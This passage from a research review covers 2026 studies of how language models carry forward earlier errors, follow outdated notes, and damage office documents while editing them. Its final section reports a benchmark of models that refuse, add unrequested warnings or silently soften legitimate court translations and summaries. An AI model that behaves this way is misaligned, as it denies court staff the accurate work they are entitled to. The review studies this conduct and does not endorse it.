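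Both causes mattered. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a long list of wrong answers. The experiment shows that the effect occurs, but it does not establish this explanation.

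Length affected larger models much less. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they too became less accurate as the researchers added errors to the history, so size alone did not remove self-conditioning.

This is amplification. Turn accuracy does not penalise a model for inheriting a wrong total, so persistence alone could not have lowered it.

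Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in more realistic tasks by reading notes on failed runs from three benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through software over many steps. They estimated that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. They did not rerun these tasks without the first mistake, so the figures don't show that it caused the failure.

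In ordinary prose, cause and effect are harder to separate. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 answers that contained a wrong fact, corrected the first wrong fact in each and had the model write the rest again. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing the first wrong fact with a different wrong fact lowered the share about as much, so the improvement did not depend on the first fact being right and is not strong evidence that early errors cause later ones.

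### Thinking, self-checks and a shorter history

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models in thinking mode, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have left less for the model to imitate.

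Gemma3 models, which lack this training, still became less accurate after wrong answers when asked to think step by step. This test is harder to interpret because the models stopped reasoning unless their history contained earlier reasoning, which the researchers had to generate artificially.

The models were also told to check their last total on every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

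Shortening the visible history worked better. Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the shortest histories helped most. The running sum suits this remedy unusually well because the model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the new word, whereas an editor checking chapter 30 against chapter 1 needs both chapters. If the latest total is wrong, a short history still carries that error forward, so the remedy makes an early mistake less likely to cause new ones but doesn't correct it.

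Later work shows that thinking does not protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with one or two failed solutions, and told them to check these before writing their own. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the models on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

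| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The two strongest models lost only a few points, and none on some other problem sets. Many of the open models lost 10 to 20 points or more. Telling the open models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle, their new solutions were also more similar to the failed draft than solutions written without one. Qwen3 resisted a wrong total in the running sum but not a failed proof, perhaps because only the proof contains a method to copy.

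*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding when earlier mistakes were planted in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Often the model gave the planted answer again. Repeating a wrong answer to the same question is one mistake persisting, even when it lowers accuracy a great deal. In small open models, accuracy fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. Training on examples with artificial errors improved results in conversations containing earlier mistakes by 43–60% compared with ordinary training, but only a model's developer or someone with access to its files can do this.

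### A counter that stays wrong

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off on a ledger of up to 400 records. For each record, the model had to write the number of records so far, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and copy a short piece of text. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead. The record count was never wrong in 20 ordinary runs, which totalled 8,000 steps.

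Serval then changed one number in the model's history. It added 10 to the counter in a line the model wrote shortly after step 100, so that 101, for example, became 111. In all 20 runs, the counter was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later.

This is an example of persistence, since the model kept adding one correctly and every later line was wrong only because of the original mistake. The model was instructed to carry the count forward and had no separate tally to check it against. Sinha and colleagues' models had the harder task of doing a lookup and an addition on every turn, which may be why they made new errors and Serval's did not.

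In another 20 runs, Serval added an exact reminder of the last valid count before each later message. The counter returned to the true value in all 20, usually after one step and always within two.

Irrelevant text disrupted the count more than expected. When Serval inserted unrelated prose and made-up codes before every record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on each of two computers. The count was wrong on 68% of lines on the first computer and 63% on the second. The same text had little or no measurable effect on copying the code and adding the two numbers. Useful text could also disrupt the count. A list of codes already seen helped the model recognise duplicates, but the counter failed in every run.

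Serval tested whether reminders could repair the count under this repeated disruption. Each row covers 20 runs of 200 steps.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and neutral filler | 19 | 43% |
| Irrelevant text, with one reminder after the first error | 15 | 21% |
| Irrelevant text and a reminder every time | 0 | 0% |

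The filler was as long as the reminder, so the extra length did not cause the repair. A single reminder did not work reliably. Of the 15 runs that needed one, four recovered and stayed correct, four recovered but later failed again, one recovered only briefly, five never recovered, and one ended too soon to judge.

The reminders came from a program that already had the exact count. If only the count matters, it would be simpler to have the program write it, as with the YAML settings. Reminders are more useful when the model must use a known value for something else, such as keeping a contract's start date consistent in new paragraphs.

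The ledger also shows why a rising error rate is weak evidence of amplification. False reports of duplicates rose from 1 in 3,860 steps with new codes in the first half to 39 in 3,740 in the second, when the model had many more codes to confuse. The rate of mistakes about duplicates still rose when Serval counted only steps up to a run's first error of any kind, and earlier mistakes can't explain that rise. This check is based on very few errors.

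### Outdated notes passed to another model

An agent often hands part of its work to a sub-agent, a second run of a model that may receive the agent's notes. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested what happens when those notes contain a conclusion that later evidence has overturned. In one task, a list shows groceries of $40 and $30, and restaurant bills of $50, $25 and $40, so restaurants are the largest expense, at $115 against $70. An outdated note lists groceries as the largest expense, which was true before the last restaurant bills arrived. A current note correctly lists restaurants.

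The full list was always available, so the model could ignore both notes and add up the amounts. The researchers repeated the outdated note up to 32 times to make its effect visible. The table shows how often Qwen3 models of different sizes chose the right answer from four options, with thinking turned off. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

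| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and current note | Both, plus 32 outdated copies | Evidence and 32 outdated copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | 82% | 53% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 97% | 47% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

The last column comes from a separate test in which the scores with evidence alone were slightly different. The 4B and 8B models almost always resisted the outdated note when they also had a current one. Without the current note, they followed the outdated one in 90% and 94% of cases, although they could usually work out the answer from the list alone. They had apparently resisted the outdated note by comparing it with the correct one rather than by checking the list.

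The 1.7B model did worse with both kinds of note than with no notes at all. Control texts of the same length did not lower its performance, so the content of the notes mattered. The drop disappeared when the outdated copies came before the other notes instead of after them. Turning on thinking did not help this model.

Thirty-two copies of an outdated note are unusual, and a single copy did not cancel the benefit of the current note. But in a more realistic version, the first model wrote its own notes, with totals, before and after it saw the latest bills. There, a single outdated note lowered the 1.7B model's score to 17 points below its score with evidence alone. The 4B and 8B models showed no clear harm, but outdated notes did harm Llama-3.1-8B on a harder version of the summing task, so size did not fully protect against the problem.

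When a sub-agent adopts the outdated conclusion, the error persists. The experiment ends after one choice, so it doesn't test whether following the note would lead to further mistakes, such as cutting the wrong budget.

Passing on only the evidence and the current note worked best. However, Hu and Ramachandran knew which note was current, and an agent that has not detected its mistake could not identify that note.

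### Cleaning the history when the error is still there

If earlier mistakes mislead a model, deleting them from its history seems sensible. In ordinary conversations, models can do without much of that history. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested GPT-5.2 and three open models on real chats. When they replaced the earlier replies with one-sentence summaries, or kept only the last exchange, a GPT-5 judge often rated the answers as good as those produced with the full history. Deleting the whole history made answers considerably worse.

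A detail left over from an earlier reply can also cause a new error. In one example, a user asked for code that grouped data with one method, then asked for a different method. When the model could see its earlier reply, it carried over a setting that did not belong in the new code. Without that reply, it wrote the code correctly.

The benefits are less dependable when a model revises its own text. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) reports that removing earlier drafts and comments could either help a model break out of a repeating pattern or make it harder to do so, depending on the model and task. Even when the next draft changed a lot, the final result often improved little.

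Deleting a mistake from an agent's history also leaves it in the file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers collected 319 cases in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. The two models then took over with different versions of the history, while the grid still contained the error. The researchers measured how many of the next few unfinished entries were filled in correctly.

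The models got 66% of these entries right when the history included a truthful note naming the mistake and giving the correct value, compared with 51% after a neutral note of equal length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the correct value, the models got 44% right, compared with 50% for the unedited history. The truthful note and the rewritten history both showed the correct value, but the rewritten history presented the entry as finished, which may have discouraged the models from fixing it.

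The truthful note mainly helped with the entry it named, and it required someone to know the correct value. In a separate test with everyday apps, falsely reporting that a database change had succeeded, rather than accurately reporting that it had failed, lowered task success from 45% to 28%.

### How far this applies to documents

The persistence of mistakes is the finding most likely to carry over to document editing. A good editor leaves alone whatever the instruction does not mention, so a model that copies a wrong payment from one version of a ledger to the next is doing what the user asked. Unlike the counter, some documents contain information that can reveal the mistake, such as the individual payments behind a total. Hu and Ramachandran's results suggest that a model may still use the stated total instead of adding up the payments.

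The evidence for amplification is harder to apply to long documents. In the running-sum experiment, a model saw up to a hundred short answers in the same format, and the researchers controlled what share of them were wrong. A report with three wrong figures among thousands of correct ones gives the model much less of a pattern to continue. In DELEGATE-52, any self-conditioning would also have to come from errors in the document itself, and none of these experiments tested that.

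Results from small models and non-thinking modes probably overstate the danger for someone using a leading model today. Serval tested the altered counter, the inserted text and the reminders only on Qwen3-8B, with a ledger in French, and Hu and Ramachandran tested no model larger than 14B. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost far less accuracy from wrong drafts than smaller models did. But some thinking models lost at least half their accuracy in that test, so thinking does not remove the need for checks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also left about half of the entries in the grid wrong when nobody pointed out the error, although some of those entries would have been difficult anyway.

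The remedies need some adaptation. Software could give the model a list of confirmed names, dates and amounts with every chapter, much like Serval's repeated reminder. The list would have to stay current, because a model can follow an outdated note even when its input also contains the right answer. It should also be short, because extra text easily disrupted the counter.

Correcting the first mistake is not always enough either. In the company history, changing the founding year from 1978 to 1987 in chapter 1 would leave the wrong anniversary in chapter 12. *EditPropBench* (2026) changed facts in 89 scientific manuscripts and checked whether models updated the statements that depended on them. Even the best of five systems missed about 30% of the harder cases, in which the text referred to the old fact only indirectly.

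## Editing office documents without damaging the rest

An edit can change too little or too much. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks a model to correct a figure for California's electricity in a workbook, from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours, and to update the slides for a meeting. The model also has to update the chart in the slides and any conclusions that depend on the figure. Fixing only the workbook would change too little, while rewriting the raw records as well would change too much.

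Much of the content of an office file is invisible on the page, a difficulty that the plain-text files in DELEGATE-52 did not have. A total in Excel is usually a formula, and a Word heading carries a style that Word uses to build the table of contents. If a model replaces a formula with its current result, the sheet looks the same, but the total no longer updates when someone corrects a payment.

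### What DocOps checks

*DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 210 tasks in Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. For each task, a program opens the finished file and checks the underlying structure, the required wording, and whether certain other parts of the file are unchanged. A model passes a task only if the file passes every check. In one Excel task, two cells must contain working formulas that come to 9,125 and 3,385, so a model that types in the correct numbers fails.

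The preservation checks cover only what the researchers specified for each task, such as protected styles or other worksheets. One output passed even though the model had changed the slide dimensions while reordering the slides. Such misses seem to be rare. A human reviewer agreed with 122 of 128 verdicts, and when the researchers planted 180 errors in correct files, the checks caught 174, including 34 of 36 changes to content that should have stayed the same.

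The harness made a large difference. DocTools offers a fixed set of document commands, while Terminus-2 lets the model run its own programs on the files. The last column gives each model's best result with either OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, or Anthropic's, Claude Code.

| Model | DocTools | Terminus-2 | Codex or Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.8% | 52.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.9% | 45.2% | 66.2% |
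| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 41.9% | 55.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9.5% | 47.6% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8.1% | 23.3% | 18.1% |

DocTools also allowed far fewer steps than the 200 turns given to Terminus-2, which may partly explain its poor results. Written guidance on handling each file type helped much less than changing the harness. It raised GPT-5.5's pass rate by 2.4 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.3.

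### Longer tasks and dependent steps

The tasks have four levels of difficulty. Fifty require a single edit, 40 combine several edits in one file, 60 involve a longer workflow in one file, and 60 draw on several files. GPT-5.5 passed an average of 72.5% of the single-edit tasks across its harness settings, but only 23.7% of the multi-file tasks. The DocTools setting lowers both averages, but even if GPT-5.5 failed every multi-file task with DocTools, its average on those tasks in the other settings would be only about 32%.

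Errors accumulating across edits could alone explain a drop this large. If each edit succeeds 72.5% of the time, four independent edits would all succeed 28% of the time, and five would all succeed 20% of the time. Most of the multi-file tasks combine at least four kinds of operation.

File type also matters. Across all models, the average pass rate on Excel tasks fell from 43.3% for short combinations of edits to 5.8% for longer workflows. On the longer workflows, models passed 12.9% of PowerPoint tasks, 20.3% of Word tasks and 23.3% of PDF tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute the low Excel score to the links between formulas, cells and sheets, which let one error spread through a workbook. The task list supports this explanation. Word workflows combine slightly more kinds of operation than Excel ones (5.6 on average, against 5.2), yet their pass rate was over three times as high.

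Models most often failed by producing a file that looked plausible but broke a specific requirement, for example by using a fixed number instead of a formula. They also lost track of page order or hidden sheets, and damaged tables, styles and bookmarks. The study does not separately report how often models left the rest of a document unchanged.

### Real lists and typed bullets

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use Word's own structures. If a model types a number in front of each line, the result looks like a numbered list, but Word does not treat it as one and will not renumber it when someone inserts a new item.

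The benchmark has 546 tasks with a single edit and 96 with several. A program reads the relevant properties through Word and checks selected surroundings, such as the neighbouring text or the number of paragraphs. The table shows the share of tasks passed by six of the eight systems and by three people. The people edited by hand in Word and could look up help if they chose to make a second attempt.

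| System | Single edits | Several edits | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 61.5% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.4% | 53.1% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.9% | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 58.2% | 39.6% | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 47.3% | 29.2% | 44.5% |
| People (average) | 85.2% | 69.4% | 82.8% |

These pass rates are a poor measure of silent damage, because they also count a missing file as a failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had a limit of 50 steps and ten minutes per task, returned no file in 41.7% of cases. It therefore returned a wrong file in at most 2% of cases, compared with 9% for Opus 5 and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini may have finished mainly the easier tasks, but its usual failure was a missing file, which a user would notice immediately.

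Preservation counts towards the pass verdict but has no separate rate. Park and colleagues examined all 59 wrong files from Opus 5. In 23, the right object had a wrong setting, and in 20, the structure was wrong. Only five, less than 1% of the 642 tasks, mainly involved a misplaced or unrequested change. But the researchers built each document to contain only what the edit needed, so there was little else to damage.

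Opus 5 also did worse when a request combined many edits. It passed 88.7% of tasks with two edits and 69.2% of those with five or six. Edits it could make when they were requested alone still succeeded more than 90% of the time in larger requests, regardless of their size. This pattern is consistent with failures accumulating because each added edit is another chance to fail.

The study also shows that a visual check easily misses such errors. Three people judged 258 edited documents, and the majority rejected 91. A program that compared images of the pages with a correct version accepted 41 of those 91 at its looser setting. GPT-6 Astra, which could inspect the files with tools but did not see the correct version, accepted 11. The benchmark's own checks accepted five, but they also rejected 28 of the 167 documents that people considered correct, so the benchmark's pass rates are probably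 somewhat too low.

### Working out the edit from the document

Real requests often leave out details. For *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) took Word documents from the web and reset the formatting of one object in each, such as a heading, table or picture. The model had to restore the original formatting. Every document contained at least one matching object of the same type, so the correct formatting was always available in the document.

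Each of the 280 edits came with three kinds of instruction. The first listed every change, the second named an object to copy, and the third only identified the object that needed work. An edit passed only if every changed property was right. A separate preservation check covered the text, formatting and structure of the other objects it could read, and any difference meant failure. The last column averages this check over the three kinds of instruction.

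| Model | Changes listed | Object to copy named | Model must infer | Rest preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 77.1% | 40.7% | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 56.8% | 29.3% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 43.6% | 25.7% | 62.7% |
| GLM 5.2 | 31.4% | 56.4% | 20.0% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.4% | 32.1% | 23.2% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% | 41.8% | 15.4% | 85.1% |
| People | 50.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | not reported |

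A model can be good at making the requested edits and still damage the rest of the document. GPT-5.5 beat GLM 5.2 by 24 points when the instruction listed every change, but it preserved the rest of the document far less often. Some of the gap in preservation may come from missing or unreadable files, since the preservation rate covers all 280 tasks. A high preservation rate can also be misleading, because a model that makes no edits at all would preserve the whole document.

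The study does not report how often a model both passed an edit and preserved the rest of the document. Opus 4.6 passed 60.2% of edits on average and preserved the rest in 90.6% of cases, so it must have done both in 50.8% to 60.2% of cases.

GPT-5.5 had trouble making the edits as well as inferring them. When it only had to choose an object to copy, it chose a suitable one 81.2% of the time. Its pass rate on the actual edits rose to only 45.4% when it was told the object and the properties to change, and to 55.4% when it was given every value. People mostly failed by overlooking a property. They got 76.9% of individual properties right, about the same as Opus 4.6, but passed fewer tasks than it did.

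Some failures came from how models edited the files. A Word document is a compressed package of smaller files, and some models unpacked it, changed the contents and repacked it. This can break links between the smaller files, and Word may then be unable to open the document or may discard the changes without warning. In other cases, new formatting spread to unrelated objects.

### Finding the passages that an edit affects

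A model also has to find text elsewhere in the document that an edit has made wrong. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the connections between parts of a document in a graph. Two parts are linked if one cites the other, contains it or is needed to understand it, or if they cover similar topics.

Suppose a report has Costs as Section 3, Staffing as Section 4 and Risks as Section 5, and a user asks a model to move Section 5 before Section 3. Risks becomes Section 3, Costs becomes Section 4 and Staffing becomes Section 5. LEDGER would handle the request in four steps:

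1. It looks up the sections in the graph and follows the links to passages that cite or depend on them, such as a sentence in Section 6 that mentions "the costs in Section 3".
2. It gives the model these passages, with explicit references first, up to a limit of about 1,500 tokens.
3. The model moves the section and corrects the affected passages, so the sentence in Section 6 now cites Section 4.
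4. Software checks that every cited part exists, looks for changed terms and shifts in meaning, and updates the graph.

The model has to replace all the section numbers at once. If it first changed every "Section 5" to "Section 3" and then every "Section 3" to "Section 4", references to Risks would point to Costs. The check in the fourth step could miss this error because it mainly tests whether a cited section exists. Word's own cross-references are preferable to typed ones because Word can update their numbers, which avoids much of the problem.

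Wang and colleagues compared LEDGER with five other ways of choosing what the model reads, using 1,900 test cases and six models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Consistency here means references, terms and section numbering still fit together after the edit.

| What the model reads | Consistency |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 tokens around the edit | 44.2% |
| Passages on similar topics | 49.8% |
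| The whole document | 56.6% |
| Earlier interactions and similar passages | 58.3% |
| Similar passages and the sections around them | 63.5% |
| Passages chosen by LEDGER | 76.5% |

The comparison with the whole-document baseline probably overstates LEDGER's advantage. The baseline model could change only the target section, so it could not repair references in other sections. The study describes LEDGER as having the same restriction, but the worked example shows LEDGER changing several sections. A fairer test kept the rest of LEDGER and gave the model the whole document instead of selected passages. Consistency fell from 76.2% to 68.3%, so selecting passages does seem to help.

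The overall pass rate rose from 41% to 78%, but that figure is doubtful. A case should pass only if it meets every criterion, yet LEDGER's pass rate is higher than each of its scores for consistency, valid references and edit quality.

LEDGER was weakest at moving and renumbering sections, with a consistency of 54%, compared with 86% for edits to material that other passages cite. Real reports could be harder, because the researchers generated their documents and inserted many references from templates, such as "see Section 4". These are easier to find than the indirect mentions that models often missed in EditPropBench. LEDGER also converts documents to a web format before editing, so the results don't show whether it can preserve Word's own structures.

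### Whether targeted edits prevent silent damage

Changing only the relevant passages reduces how much text a model can damage, but software still has to put each change in the right place. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested a common method in which the model gives a piece of text to find and its replacement. Even with correct edits supplied by the researchers, the software changed the wrong passage in 11 of 97 cases because the text to find appeared more than once and the software replaced the first match.

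Lists of changed lines, the format that failed in *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML*, have a similar problem. A standard tool silently misapplied 14% of the lists it accepted. A stricter tool that located each change by its content made no such mistakes, but produced the right result in only 67.5% of cases. Refused edits are inconvenient, but the user knows they weren't applied.

Better tools clearly help. The basic harness in DELEGATE-52 lowered scores, while in DocOps GPT-5.5's score ranged from 14% to 67% depending on the harness. But DocOps did not test models without tools, so it can't show that working with tools is safer than rewriting the whole file.

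These results also cannot be compared directly with the scores after 20 edits in DELEGATE-52. Most of the office tests end after one request, are graded pass or fail, and can reject a document for one wrong border, whereas DELEGATE-52 gives partial credit and ignores formatting. A rough calculation shows how much the choice of test matters. If Opus 4.6 preserved the rest of a document in 90.6% of edits, independently each time, only about 14% of documents would get through 20 edits without an unwanted change. At the rate of unwanted changes found for Opus 5 in WordEval, about 86% would. The models, documents and checks all differ, so neither figure can be used to predict results for an ordinary report.

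Users can catch much of this damage by comparing the edited file with the original, because everything outside the request should be unchanged. A program can list every object that differs after each edit. The list would show a rewritten record or a lost formula, but not a reference left as "Section 3" when it should now be "Section 4", because that text has not changed.

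## Refusals, warnings and softened wording in criminal court texts

A model that can translate or summarise other documents accurately may fail when the text describes a rape or a killing. Developers train their models to avoid producing harmful content, and a court ruling can look like such content even when the request is legitimate.

Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court work with criminal court texts every day. According to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the court has 40 judges and more than 170 clerks, hears 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year, and introduced an internal chatbot, ChatTF, in 2025. Brunner (2026), in *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court*, lists translation and summaries among the court's uses of AI. ChatTF offers the open-weight models Llama 3.3 and Apertus, and staff can give them a text without removing the names. The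 court's rules forbid drafting with ChatTF, and a legal professional always makes the decision.

Translations and summaries have to keep the disturbing details because a case can depend on them. If a ruling describes a man holding a knife to a woman's throat, a translation that says only that he threatened her omits the weapon, which may be the basis for a more serious charge.

### Refusal, disclaimer and softening

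*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein et al., 2026) introduces TF-RefusalBench, a benchmark built from the court's published rulings. It separates outcomes that a single failure rate would combine. In a refusal, the model declines the task because of the content. With a disclaimer, it completes the task but adds an unrequested warning or comment about the content. With softening, it completes the task but weakens or omits sensitive details without saying so.

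In one example, three models had to summarise a passage about a father's sexual abuse of his young daughter. Llama 3.3 refused. Gemma 4 wrote the summary but began by calling the act "horrific" and ended with a note to the reader. Qwen3 wrote only the summary. A clerk can delete Gemma's additions, but Wuhrmann and colleagues point out that court staff may see them as an attempt to influence their view of the case. Softened wording is harder to deal with because a reader can detect it only by checking the original.

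### How the benchmark works

The researchers started with more than 15,000 documents that the court's criminal division had issued since 2000. They kept paragraphs of over 1,000 characters that contained at least one term from a list of obscene, sexual and violent words, which left 648 extracts. Three judge models then compared extracts in pairs and chose the one that described more severe harm.

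The Bradley–Terry model turned these choices into a ranking. It gives each extract a score s, so that extract i beats extract j with probability sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). For example, an extract with a score of 3 has a 75% chance of beating one with a score of 1. The 100 highest-ranked extracts went into the benchmark, of which 89 concern sexual offences or minors and 11 concern physical violence.

Of the 100 original extracts, 71 were in German and 29 in French. Grok 4.3 translated them so that each was available in German, French, Italian and English. The researchers chose Grok for its weak safeguards, since most mainstream models refused to translate some extracts.

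Each of the 400 texts had six translation prompts and seven summary prompts, for 5,200 prompts in total. The instruction was always in the language of the text or the language of the output. Five open-weight models answered every prompt three times, giving 15,600 responses per model.

Three further judge models labelled the responses by majority vote. Their agreement was almost perfect for refusals, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of about 0.98, and lower for disclaimers, at 0.74 to 0.80. The researchers did not check these labels against human ratings. The judges received only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they would have missed a warning at the end of a longer translation.

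### Results for the five models

| Model | Refusals, summaries | Refusals, translations | Disclaimers, summaries | Disclaimers, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma refused only about 14 of its 7,200 translations but added a disclaimer to about 1,900. A benchmark that counted only refusals would rate it almost as highly as Qwen3. GPT-OSS refused often but never added a disclaimer. Qwen3 had no refusals or disclaimers, the best result on both measures, but these counts don't measure softened wording or the quality of its translations.

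Llama and Gemma added disclaimers far more often to translations than to summaries. Wuhrmann and colleagues write that this is true of models in general, but Apertus added slightly more disclaimers to summaries.

The rates apply to some of the most disturbing passages in the court's rulings and would be much lower for its ordinary work. In a summarization test on all 648 extracts, refusals and disclaimers were rare beyond roughly the 100 most severe. The researchers chose models similar to those the court runs itself, so the results do not cover closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

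### The effect of language

The next table shows how often the models refused or added a disclaimer when translating into each language.

| Outcome and model | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, Llama | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| Refusals, GPT-OSS | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Disclaimers, Llama | 11.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Disclaimers, Apertus | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
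| Disclaimers, Gemma | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

Llama refused about seven times as often when translating into French as into German. A test with only English output would have missed this difference and made Apertus and Gemma look worse than they are in the court's working languages.

Differences between the source texts could explain a small part of the gap. Translations into German never start from the German originals, so most start from Grok's translations, which may be milder than the court's wording. But GPT-OSS worked from the same texts and refused at similar rates in French and German. Wuhrmann and colleagues suggest instead that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages.

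Older systems had the same weakness. *MultiSlav* (2025), which tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, describes an English sentence about an exploding apartment that was translated into Polish but triggered a content filter during translation into Czech.

Writing the instruction in the language of the source text, rather than that of the output, also multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. If a model refuses 5% of requests with the instruction in the output language, these ratios would raise the rate to about 8% and 12%. This comparison isolates the effect of the instruction's language unusually well because the text and the output language stay the same.

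These are averages, however, and a clerk who uses Llama to translate into French would gain little by writing the instruction in French. Llama refused about 13% or more of these requests even with a French instruction, judging by the rates that Wuhrmann and colleagues report for each source, output and instruction language.

### The same request with different results

Across the five models, 81.1% of prompts produced no refusal or disclaimer in any of the three runs. Another 8.2% produced one in a single run, 4.7% in two runs and 6.0% in all three. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation to chance in how the model samples its answer. Readers can reproduce this calculation from the published figures.

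Each response counts as 1 if it contains a refusal or disclaimer and as 0 otherwise. The average is 0.1187, so the total variance is 0.1187 × 0.8813, or 0.1046. Prompts that gave the same result in all three runs add nothing to the variation between runs. The 12.9% of prompts with mixed results each have a variance of 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.2222, so they contribute 0.129 × 0.2222, or 0.0287. Variation between runs therefore accounts for 0.0287 / 0.1046, or 27%, of the total variance.

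The true share is probably higher, because three runs are too few to reveal all the variation. A prompt with a 50% chance of refusal would still give the same result in all three runs a quarter of the time. The standard correction for small samples raises the estimate to about 41%.

A clerk whose request fails may succeed by sending it again. A test with one run per prompt would have caught, on average, only about 63% of the prompts that caused a refusal or disclaimer in at least one of three runs.

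### One sentence about the court

The main test used no system prompt, which is a standing instruction that software places before the user's request. In a follow-up with Llama, the researchers tried 13 system prompts on 250 requests that had led to a refusal or disclaimer and 250 that had not. A single sentence identifying the model as an assistant at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court halved the refusal rate and reduced disclaimers. Refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the request.

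A much longer system prompt described the court's work and told the model to reproduce explicit material in full, without refusing, softening or adding warnings. It mainly suppressed disclaimers and reduced refusals only moderately. Naming the explicit material may have made Llama more likely to refuse, but the experiment did not test this. The researchers ran each system prompt only once per request and say that confirming some of the effects requires a larger analysis.

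Mentioning a court in a prompt can also increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that invoking legal authority had this effect in four small open-weight models, including on real legal documents, though the size of the effect differed between English, French and German. An earlier version of the study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), points to a similar result in cybersecurity, where telling a model that the user had authorisation made it refuse more. A court would have to test its prompts on the model and in the languages it uses.

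Changing Llama's weights, the internal values set in training, eliminated its refusals on the benchmark, but the share of harmful requests that succeeded in a standard safety test rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

### Why softening is hard to measure

The judge models also assessed whether each response had softened the passage, but their judgments were inconsistent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 for summaries and 0.05 for translations, the latter barely better than chance. Wuhrmann and colleagues therefore left softening out of their main results.

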